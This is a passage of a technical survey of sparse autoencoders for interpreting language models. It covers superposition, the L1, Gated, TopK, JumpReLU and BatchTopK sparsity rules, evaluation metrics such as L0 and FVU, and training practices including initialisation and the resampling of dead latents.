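# Sparse autoencoders: how far their designs, training recipes and evaluation metrics have settled

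## What a sparse autoencoder does and what a settled recipe would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the numbers computed at some point inside the larger model, rewrites them as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, hope that each entry in the long list will stand for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal language. The method became popular in 2023. Since then, research groups have changed nearly every part of it, and they now disagree about what it is good for.

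### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. The layers also contain blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and each neuron supplies one number in its block's activation. An obvious way to study the model is to look at the text that gives each neuron a high value.

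Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an analyst learns little from seeing one fire, because any of several unrelated things may have set it off. Individual entries of the residual stream are even less informative. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is little reason to expect them to mean anything on their own.

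The leading explanation is superposition. It assumes that a feature, meaning a property that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more at *nearly* right angles. A network could use these to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features would then interfere with one another, because the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others. This interference does little harm if each feature occurs rarely.

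Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in a very small network. The network had to reconstruct the values of five artificial features, which differed in importance, from a hidden layer of two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were usually present, but stored more than two when they were usually absent. The network's output passed through a ReLU, a nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, which filtered out some of the interference. A purely linear network never stored the extra features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

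Polysemantic neurons are an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways in which a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues ran into a further one when they tried to build language models free of superposition. They went as far as training models in which only one neuron fires at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures. Their explanation uses a single neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of them, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. After this the team gave up on redesigning the language model and turned to taking apart the activations of finished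 ones. (The retreat from neurons is itself in dispute again: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs.)

### Dictionary learning

If superposition holds, the task is to find the feature directions from the activations alone. Neuroscientists already had a method for a similar problem. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the vision researchers Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to represent any natural image. They wrote each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns. They chose the patterns and weights to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty that rises as activity spreads over more of the weights. One of the three penalties they tried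 was the absolute size of the weights. The learned patterns were localised and oriented, much like the stimuli that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

Olshausen and Field's follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on the case where there are more patterns than dimensions in the data. The patterns then overlap, and the pressure towards sparsity limits each image to the patterns needed to represent it. Superposition poses the same problem, because there are more directions than dimensions and only a few directions are in use at once. Researchers call the set of patterns a dictionary and the search for it dictionary learning.

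The 1996 method solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. An SAE instead makes a single pass through a trained layer, which is cruder but takes much less compute. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods and chose the SAE partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find directions that the language model cannot access, whereas an SAE has roughly the power of one of the model's own MLP layers.

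### The equations

Let x be an activation. The encoder turns it into a code c, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

c = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dc + b

Training determines the matrices E and D and the vectors of constants a and b. Each entry of the code is called a latent. Each latent has a row in E, which is the direction the encoder checks for, and a column in D, which is the direction the decoder adds back. The columns of D form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. Bricken and colleagues called the latents "features", and much of the literature still does. Researchers dispute whether latents match the features that the model represents, so it is better not to use the two words interchangeably.

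In the original recipe, training lowers this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the m code values (the ReLU ensures none are negative) times a constant λ that sets how much sparsity counts relative to error. The columns of D must keep a length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code values and lengthening the columns to match. The essay *Methodological disaster zone* notes that without any penalty, a wide SAE could nearly copy its input, which would explain nothing.

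Researchers usually describe a trained SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error relative to the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus FVU. A larger λ lowers L0 and raises FVU, so neither measure is very informative without the other. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range for L0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. In the sparsest of these, with an L0 of 80, about one latent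 in 900 is active on a given token.

### A small example

Take activations with only two dimensions, and three features whose directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Only the first feature is present, with strength 2, so x = (2, 0). We assume that training has found the right directions, which are the rows of E and the columns of D, and that b is zero and every entry of a is −0.2. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. Adding a gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The code is (1.8, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (1.8, 0), and the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04.

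One latent fired, so L0 is 1. FVU is computed over a whole dataset, so suppose each of the three features appears alone, equally often and always with strength 2. The mean activation is then (0, 0), the variance is 4, and the squared error is always 0.04, so FVU is 0.04 ÷ 4 = 0.01.

The penalty lowers the code value from 2 to 1.8. With λ = 0.4, the loss on this activation is (2 − c₁)² + 0.4c₁, which is lowest at c₁ = 1.8. Later designs were meant to remove this shrinkage. The penalty is still needed, because squared error alone doesn't determine the code. The three directions add up to zero, so the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (7, 5, 5) all reconstruct x perfectly. Their sums are 2, 5 and 17, so the penalty is smallest for the first.

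Two features interfere when they occur together. If the first and second are both present with strength 2, x is (1, 1.73), and the encoder outputs only 0.8 for each. The squared error rises to 1.44, 36 times as large as before.

Nobody knows a real model's directions beforehand, and good values of L0 and FVU do not prove that an SAE has found them. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. L0 and FVU are proxy metrics, which researchers can compute as substitutes for what they want to measure.

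### The first results

Two papers brought the method to wide attention in autumn 2023. Both followed a 2022 interim report in which Lee Sharkey and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. The two teams used the same loss but differed in many other choices.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | One-layer transformer | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models |
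| What the SAE reconstructs | MLP activations (512 numbers) | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers) |
| Width relative to the activation | 1 to 256 times, mostly 8 times | 2 times in the main comparison |
| Sparsity rule | L1 penalty | L1 penalty |
| Encoder and decoder | Separate weights | One shared matrix |
| Main evidence of interpretability | Blinded human ratings, plus automated scores | Automated scores |

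Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of these responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron does anything similar. When the team forced the latent to its maximum value, the model began to produce Arabic text. The team says it chose such cases because they were easy to check. For a fairer sample, one team member scored 162 latents and neurons out of 14 without knowing which was which. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. This comparison relies on one person's judgement of a very simple model.

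Cunningham and colleagues used larger models and less human labour. They scored interpretability automatically, by having a language model describe a latent from text where it fires and then use the description to predict how the latent behaves on other text. SAE latents scored higher than individual entries of the activation, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the last layer. They also tested whether latents affect the model's predictions. In sentences where Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to somebody, the model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. They could switch that prediction to another name by editing fewer SAE latents than principal components.

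Two groups working in parallel on different models had found that a simple network trained without labels gave units that were easier to interpret than neurons. Others could check this with few resources. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the core results on an open one-layer model and released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and rough training code. Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", which is the kind of problem large laboratories are good at.

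### When a part of the recipe is settled

A part of the method is settled when independent groups adopt it by default and stop arguing for it. This shows in the designs they release, the settings they copy, and the choices they no longer justify in their papers.

The shared matrix in the table is a small case where the test gives a clear result. Cunningham and colleagues argued for sharing because the direction that detects a feature should also be the one that defines it, and because sharing halves the memory. Bricken and colleagues argued for separate matrices because, when several latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder directions can then point further apart, which avoids confusing the latents. Nanda's replication supported this, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions (1 would mean identical). By 2025 Karvonen and colleagues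 were presenting separate matrices as the standard architecture without defending the choice, and Korznikov and colleagues did the same a year later.

Agreement of this kind doesn't prove that a choice is right, since groups also copy each other for convenience. It also may not last, and researchers can agree on how to build a tool while losing confidence in it. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, uses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework until too many anomalies pile up, and then begin to question the framework. Sharkey placed work on sparse dictionaries in that second stage, which Kuhn called a crisis.

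To judge whether the recipe has settled, we need to follow the purpose of SAEs as well as four more technical parts: the sparsity rule, what the SAE reconstructs, the metrics, and training settings such as the width, the target L0 and the treatment of latents that stop firing. In 2023 both teams used an L1 penalty as the sparsity rule, but one trained SAEs on MLP activations and the other mainly on the residual stream. The metrics were also unsettled from the start. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score to guide their work, found none satisfactory, and fell back on a mixture of reconstruction error, toy models, statistics on how often latents fire, and reading the latents themselves. They hoped to explain individual outputs, monitor a model for particular features and change its behaviour in predictable ways. These aims can favour different designs, because everything the SAE fails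 to reconstruct matters to someone who wants to account for a model's whole computation, but may not matter to someone watching for one feature.

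## Five ways to make the code sparse: from L1 penalties to BatchTopK

During 2024, researchers proposed four well-known replacements for the original L1 design: Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. All five designs start from the encoder's output before the ReLU step, a list of numbers that researchers call pre-activations:

z = E(x − b) + a

The decoder is also the same in all five designs. They differ in how they turn z into the code c and in their training loss.

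### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The original rule is c = ReLU(z), with λ times the sum of the code values added to the squared error. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low, but it is hard to train on a count. Training works by small adjustments that lower the loss, and a small change in a latent's value usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count gives no direction for the adjustment. The sum of the code values changes smoothly, so researchers penalize it instead. However, training can also lower the sum by making every latent fire more weakly, without switching any of them off.

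This is the shrinkage that lowered a code value from 2 to 1.8 in the earlier example. For a single latent with code value c that has to reconstruct a positive number x, the loss is (x − c)² + λc. Its slope with respect to c is −2(x − c) + λ, which is zero when

c = x − λ/2

The amount subtracted is the same for every x, so weaker activations lose a larger share of their value. With λ = 0.5, an x of 2 becomes 1.75, an x of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and anything below 0.25 becomes zero. The constant λ sets both the cut-off below which a latent is zero and the amount subtracted above it, so raising λ to get a sparser code also increases shrinkage.

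Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on Gemma-7B, an open Google model, by calculating how much larger the reconstructions would have to be to minimise the squared error. At layer 20 of the residual stream, they would have to be about 14% larger for an SAE with an L0 of 28, and 29% larger for one with an L0 of 10.

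ReLU has a related weakness even without the penalty. When a feature is absent, its latent's pre-activation is usually low, but interference from other features can make it positive. ReLU keeps these small false positives. Lowering the constant a would remove them, but would also reduce the latent's value whenever the feature is present.

### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, uses one calculation to decide whether a latent fires and another to decide how strongly. It adds a second set of pre-activations, g, which act as gates:

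g = E′(x − b) + a′

c = ReLU(z) where g is positive, and 0 elsewhere

The L1 penalty then applies only to the gates:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of ReLU(g)) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The last term is needed because each gate is either open or closed, so a small change in g usually doesn't change the code. Without this term, the gates would get a training signal only from the penalty, which pushes them all shut. The term decodes the positive gate values, as if they were a code, into a second reconstruction x̂′ and measures its error, which rewards gates that open for useful latents. Training treats the decoder as fixed in this term so that the shrunken gate values don't distort the dictionary.

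A second encoder matrix would add many parameters and much computation, so the two encoders share their directions. Each row of E is the corresponding row of E′ multiplied by a learned positive number s. The gate therefore opens exactly when z is greater than a − sa′. This makes the design equivalent to an ordinary encoder in which each latent has its own threshold. A latent above its threshold keeps its full value, and the others output zero.

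Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE needs up to 50% more computation per training step, so they made the L1 SAEs 50% wider to compensate. On Gemma-7B, the L1 SAEs had 196,608 latents and the Gated SAEs had 131,072. For each SAE, they measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced the real activations. At layer 20 of the residual stream, an L1 SAE with an L0 of 27.8 raised the loss by 0.49. A Gated SAE did equally well with an L0 of 12.3, and another with an L0 of 28.0 raised the loss by 0.25.

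Gated SAEs also did better at nearly all the other sites. At layer 20, most latents were in use in both kinds of SAE, but at layer 6 of the residual stream, more than 60% of the latents in every reported L1 SAE were dead, meaning they had stopped firing. Part of the gated SAEs' advantage at layer 6 may therefore come from the L1 SAEs' dead latents rather than from the gate itself.

The Gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage, but this explains only a small part of their advantage. In a test on the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned only a correction to the size of its code values. The correction removed the shrinkage and improved reconstruction a little, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. Apparently, training with the L1 penalty had also produced worse directions, which rescaling the code values cannot fix.

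Better reconstruction didn't make the latents noticeably easier to understand. Raters who didn't know which kind of SAE each latent came from scored 342 latents 0, 1 or 2 for interpretability. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gated design also needs an extra loss term, and a researcher who wants a particular L0 must still find the right λ by trial and error.

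### TopK SAEs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the penalty altogether. Working at OpenAI, they took up an idea that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013. For each token, the encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

c = TopK(E(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The loss contains only the squared error and a small term that revives dead latents, so it doesn't push the code values towards zero. Because L0 equals k, researchers can compare two SAEs at exactly the same sparsity. This is harder with a sparsity penalty, where they set λ and can't choose L0 directly.

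Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusting the code values to minimise the error. The best values tended to be larger than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but were as likely to be smaller as larger in TopK SAEs. As in the Gated experiment, correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had clearly lower squared error than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. On downstream loss, TopK beat every alternative, including Gated, with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK performed best overall, but their squared-error plot doesn't show an advantage over Gated.

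TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the width of the dictionary, which mattered because Gao and colleagues went on to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. TopK may also have made latents easier to describe. When Gao and colleagues described latents with short text patterns, the patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations for TopK as for ReLU, with slightly lower precision. They attribute this to TopK removing weak, spurious activations.

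The main fault of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k latents, even though a token in the middle of a technical argument probably involves more features than the marker at the start of a document. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and wrote that the constraint should ideally apply to the average number of latents per token.

The 2024 preprint of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also reports that an SAE becomes tuned to the k used in training. If more latents are active after training, the error keeps falling for values slightly above k, then gets substantially worse. A variant called Multi-TopK fixes this by adding one eighth of the loss for 4k latents to the loss for k, but it does slightly worse at k itself.

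### JumpReLU SAEs

A month after that preprint, a team that overlapped with the Gated one published a design in which the number of active latents can vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent i a threshold θᵢ and trained on the count of active latents directly:

cᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

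In one dimension, the L0 penalty affects whether a latent fires but, unlike L1, doesn't shrink its value when it does. Firing adds λ to the loss and lets the latent reproduce x exactly, while staying silent leaves an error of x². The latent should therefore fire whenever x² is greater than λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, so an x of 2 comes out as 2 and an x of 0.4 comes out as 0.

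The difficulty is how to learn the threshold. Moving θ slightly changes nothing for a given activation unless the pre-activation happens to lie right at the threshold, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the *average* loss over all activations does have a slope. If θ rises a little, the latents whose pre-activations were just above it switch off. Each of them saves λ and makes the reconstruction somewhat worse. For one latent with decoder direction d, the slope is

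(average of 2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ) × p(θ)

The average covers only activations whose pre-activation equals θ, and p(θ) is the probability density of the pre-activations at that point. If switching these latents off would increase the error by more than it reduces the penalty, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold.

No real pre-activation will equal θ exactly, so training uses those in a narrow window around it. The encoder applies the true step when it computes the code, but training substitutes a made-up slope inside the window when it calculates how to adjust θ, a method called a straight-through estimator. The window's width ε must also be chosen, since a very narrow window makes the estimates noisy and a wide one makes them biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 0.001, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of one, and found that this worked across models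 of very different sizes.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered three layers and three kinds of activation, and each trained on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently gave a lower downstream loss than Gated, and was as good as TopK or slightly better. They described JumpReLU as a "mild improvement" on existing methods. It also takes less compute to run than TopK, because it only compares each latent with its own threshold, while TopK has to partially sort all the latents. Five human raters found the latents of all three designs about equally interpretable.

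JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret. They never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, but they matter more than that share would imply because they fire so often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised the possibility that removing them would lower JumpReLU's reconstruction quality to roughly that of Gated SAEs. If so, some of JumpReLU's measured improvement over Gated SAEs comes from latents that are of little use to an analyst.

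### BatchTopK SAEs

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed TopK so that k sets the average number of active latents per token instead of the number for every token. BatchTopK pools the pre-activations from a training batch of n tokens, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the same as for TopK. Tokens with more large pre-activations get more latents, and the researcher still sets the average directly.

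The number of active latents in these SAEs varied widely, with one on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few were the beginning-of-text marker, whose activation carries little information about what follows.

An analyst can't use this rule as it stands on a new piece of text, because a latent might fire or not depending on which other tokens are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues solved this by noting the smallest value that survived in each of a number of batches and taking the average, θ. After training, the rule becomes

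cᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θ, and 0 otherwise

This is the JumpReLU formula with a single threshold shared by all latents. BatchTopK also works this way during training, because keeping the n × k largest values in a batch is the same as keeping every value at or above the smallest survivor. The threshold varies a little from batch to batch until it is frozen.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had a lower squared error and a lower downstream loss than TopK on both models. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small, at average L0s of 16, 32 and 64. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three L0s, but a lower downstream loss only at 16.

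The test may have disadvantaged JumpReLU, since each SAE was trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what Rajamanoharan and colleagues used. Bussmann and colleagues didn't check whether BatchTopK's latents were interpretable, and assumed they would resemble TopK's.

With the standard JumpReLU loss, a researcher has to try several values of λ to reach a chosen L0. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* therefore presented direct control of L0 as an advantage over JumpReLU. However, *Jumping Ahead* had already described a version of the JumpReLU loss that penalises the distance from a target L0, and the SAEs trained with it ended close to their targets.

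### One token through all five rules

Suppose that for one token the pre-activations of five latents are

z = (2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.7)

The table shows what each rule makes of them, with settings chosen for illustration.

| Rule | Setting | Code | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | λ = 0.5, so training has lowered every value by 0.25 | (1.75, 0.65, 0.25, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Gated | Each gate opens if z is above 0.25 | (2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | 3 |
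| TopK | k = 2 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| JumpReLU | Threshold of 1.0 for the second latent and 0.4 for the others | (2.0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 |
| BatchTopK | k = 2 on average, in a batch of two tokens | (2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | 3 |

The L1 and Gated SAEs select the same latents, but only the L1 SAE shrinks their values. JumpReLU keeps a latent at 0.5 and drops another at 0.9 because the second latent's threshold is higher than 0.9. Such a high threshold makes sense if that latent often reaches 0.9 through interference alone. TopK and BatchTopK rank all latents on one scale, so they can't keep the 0.5 while dropping the 0.9.

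BatchTopK also depends on the other token in the batch. Suppose its pre-activations are (0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2). BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 2.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The first token gets three latents and the second gets one, whereas TopK would have given the second token two, including the doubtful 0.4. The smallest value kept is 0.5. If this minimum averages 0.45 over many batches, a fixed threshold of 0.45 produces the same two codes.

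### Variants that did not spread

ProLU, which Glen Taggart proposed in 2024, is one of the other designs of the period that solved a real problem but didn't become standard. It uses the same thresholding function as JumpReLU but keeps the L1 penalty and estimates the threshold's gradient differently. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, it reconstructed activations less well than Gated or TopK SAEs. Two SAEs that compute their codes by the same formula can therefore perform quite differently, depending on how their parameters are learned.

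TopK reduces most of the training computation, because only k latents matter after the selection, but the encoder must still compute a pre-activation for every latent. Switch SAEs, described in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024), reduce this encoder computation by splitting the dictionary into many small TopK SAEs, called experts. A small router sends each activation to one expert, and only that expert runs.

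In experiments on GPT-2 small, each expert had 24,576 latents, so a Switch SAE with eight experts took about as much compute to run as a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents in total, and it had lower error. When the total width was fixed at 24,576, Switch SAEs were worse than TopK SAEs but mostly better than Gated and ReLU SAEs, while using up to 128 times less compute per activation.

Quality probably drops at equal width because each activation reaches only one expert, so several experts must learn their own copy of any common feature. Mudide and colleagues found that roughly 5 to 10% of latents had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in an ordinary TopK SAE. This makes the Switch design an unattractive way to save compute for an analyst who wants one latent per feature. The design is also not an alternative to the five sparsity rules, since each expert uses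 TopK.

### How far the rules converged

The four newer rules all keep a latent's value if it exceeds a threshold and set it to zero otherwise. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, each latent has a fixed threshold. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK acts as a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k latents are active. In BatchTopK, the threshold changes only from batch to batch during training and is fixed afterwards.

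*Priors in Time* (2025) relates TopK to BatchTopK through Lagrange multipliers, which here act as the penalty for one more active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for every token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. JumpReLU goes a step further and uses a single multiplier, λ, for all the data. A researcher using JumpReLU sets λ and then measures the resulting L0, whereas BatchTopK lets them set the L0 directly, and the multiplier adjusts to match.

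The two still differ in whether each latent has its own threshold, but a shared threshold can replace individual ones unless every decoder column must have length one. If columns can have any length, an SAE can double a latent's code values and halve its column without changing the reconstruction. Doubling the values has the same effect as halving that latent's threshold.

Researchers already switch between the rules after training. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a team trained a TopK SAE with k = 64 on GPT-4o, then replaced TopK with a JumpReLU with one shared threshold, set so that 64 latents were active on average. This let them compute any latent without computing the others.

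According to the 2024 preprint, a fixed threshold reconstructs as well as TopK only if the resulting L0 is lower than in training. The preprint also reports that a ReLU SAE trained with a weak L1 penalty and then given a threshold sometimes does better than one trained with a strong penalty. This supports the view that much of the benefit comes from having a threshold at all.

The reconstruction results support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and Mudide and colleagues each found that newer rules had a large advantage over L1, and Mudide and colleagues had no stake in TopK beating ReLU. The differences among the newer rules are much smaller, and their ranking changes with the model and the metric. TopK matched Gated on squared error and beat it on downstream loss. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK. BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B each did better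 in some comparisons.

In each of these papers, the team's own design came first or tied for first. People usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a small lead is weak evidence that a design is better. The designs have also been hard to tell apart on later benchmarks.

Papers from 2026 fit the view that researchers agree on using thresholds but not on a single rule. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, and cites as JumpReLU's advantage over TopK that the number of active latents can vary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its SAEs with BatchTopK and uses a fixed threshold at inference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses BatchTopK as a baseline, both alone and inside Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries within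 larger ones. A November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines both JumpReLU and TopK and repeats the argument that TopK avoids shrinkage.

New rules continue to appear. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) criticizes ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs for requiring careful tuning of λ, and proposes a design based on attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) introduces another activation function and compares it with TopK on Gemma 2 2B, at widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. For L0 between 20 and 80, the new function's reconstruction error was within 2% of TopK's at every width, and in one case slightly higher. By comparison, the earlier move from L1 to Gated roughly halved the downstream loss on Gemma-7B at the same L0.

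## Training settings: dead latents, initialisation and the choice of sparsity

Besides choosing a sparsity rule, a researcher training an SAE has to decide how to prepare the activations, how to initialise the weights, what learning rate to use, and how many latents should be active. Poor choices can leave most of the latents unused.

### From activations to a finished dictionary

The researcher first runs the language model on a large body of text and records its activations. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages, kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activations so that every batch mixed many contexts. They found it important not to train on any activation twice.

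The next step is to scale the activations, which are larger in some models than in others. Their size changes how much the sparsity penalty counts relative to the squared error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024, an informal research note, describes multiplying the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length of an activation is √n, where n is its number of dimensions. A given penalty weight λ then has roughly the same effect on different models. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead scales every activation to a length of one, so that tokens with unusually large activations don't dominate the error.

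In 2023, Bricken and colleagues initialised the weights with a standard random method. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI independently adopted another method, in which the decoder columns point in random directions and each encoder row starts as a copy of its latent's decoder column. Training can then move the two apart, unlike in the shared-matrix design of Cunningham and colleagues. Each latent initially adds back the same direction it detects, so it can reduce the error as soon as it fires. Gao and colleagues found that this initialisation substantially improved reconstruction.

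Bricken and colleagues held every decoder column at length one, so that training couldn't lower the L1 penalty by rescaling alone. Anthropic's 2024 recipe lets the lengths vary, but includes them in the penalty:

λ(c₁‖d₁‖ + c₂‖d₂‖ + … + cₘ‖dₘ‖)

Halving a code value and doubling its decoder column now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic believed this change to the penalty was its most important since 2023. TopK has no such penalty, but Gao and colleagues still reset the columns to length one after each step because doing so slightly lowered the error.

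Training uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Anthropic's 2024 default was 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 activations each. Anthropic raised λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training and lowered the learning rate, which sets the overall step size, to zero over the last 20%. Gao and colleagues tried several schedules for lowering the learning rate and found no consistent benefit.

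### Why latents die, and how to revive them

A ReLU latent outputs zero when its pre-activation is negative. A small change to its encoder row then leaves the output at zero, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. If an update makes the pre-activation negative on every input, the latent is dead and can't recover by itself. The same happens to a TopK latent that never ranks among the k largest. Bricken and colleagues linked dead latents to high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of about 2 million latents died without countermeasures.

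**Resampling.** Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents at four points during training:

1. They identified the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss.
3. They scaled this activation to length one and made it the latent's new decoder column.
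4. They pointed the encoder row in the same direction, but made it only a fifth as long as the average row of a live latent, and set its bias to zero.
5. They reset the optimiser's running statistics for the changed weights.

Each resampled latent restarts on an input that the SAE handles badly. It fires only weakly at first, which limits the disruption to the other latents. Resampling worked better than leaving latents dead or restarting them at random, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

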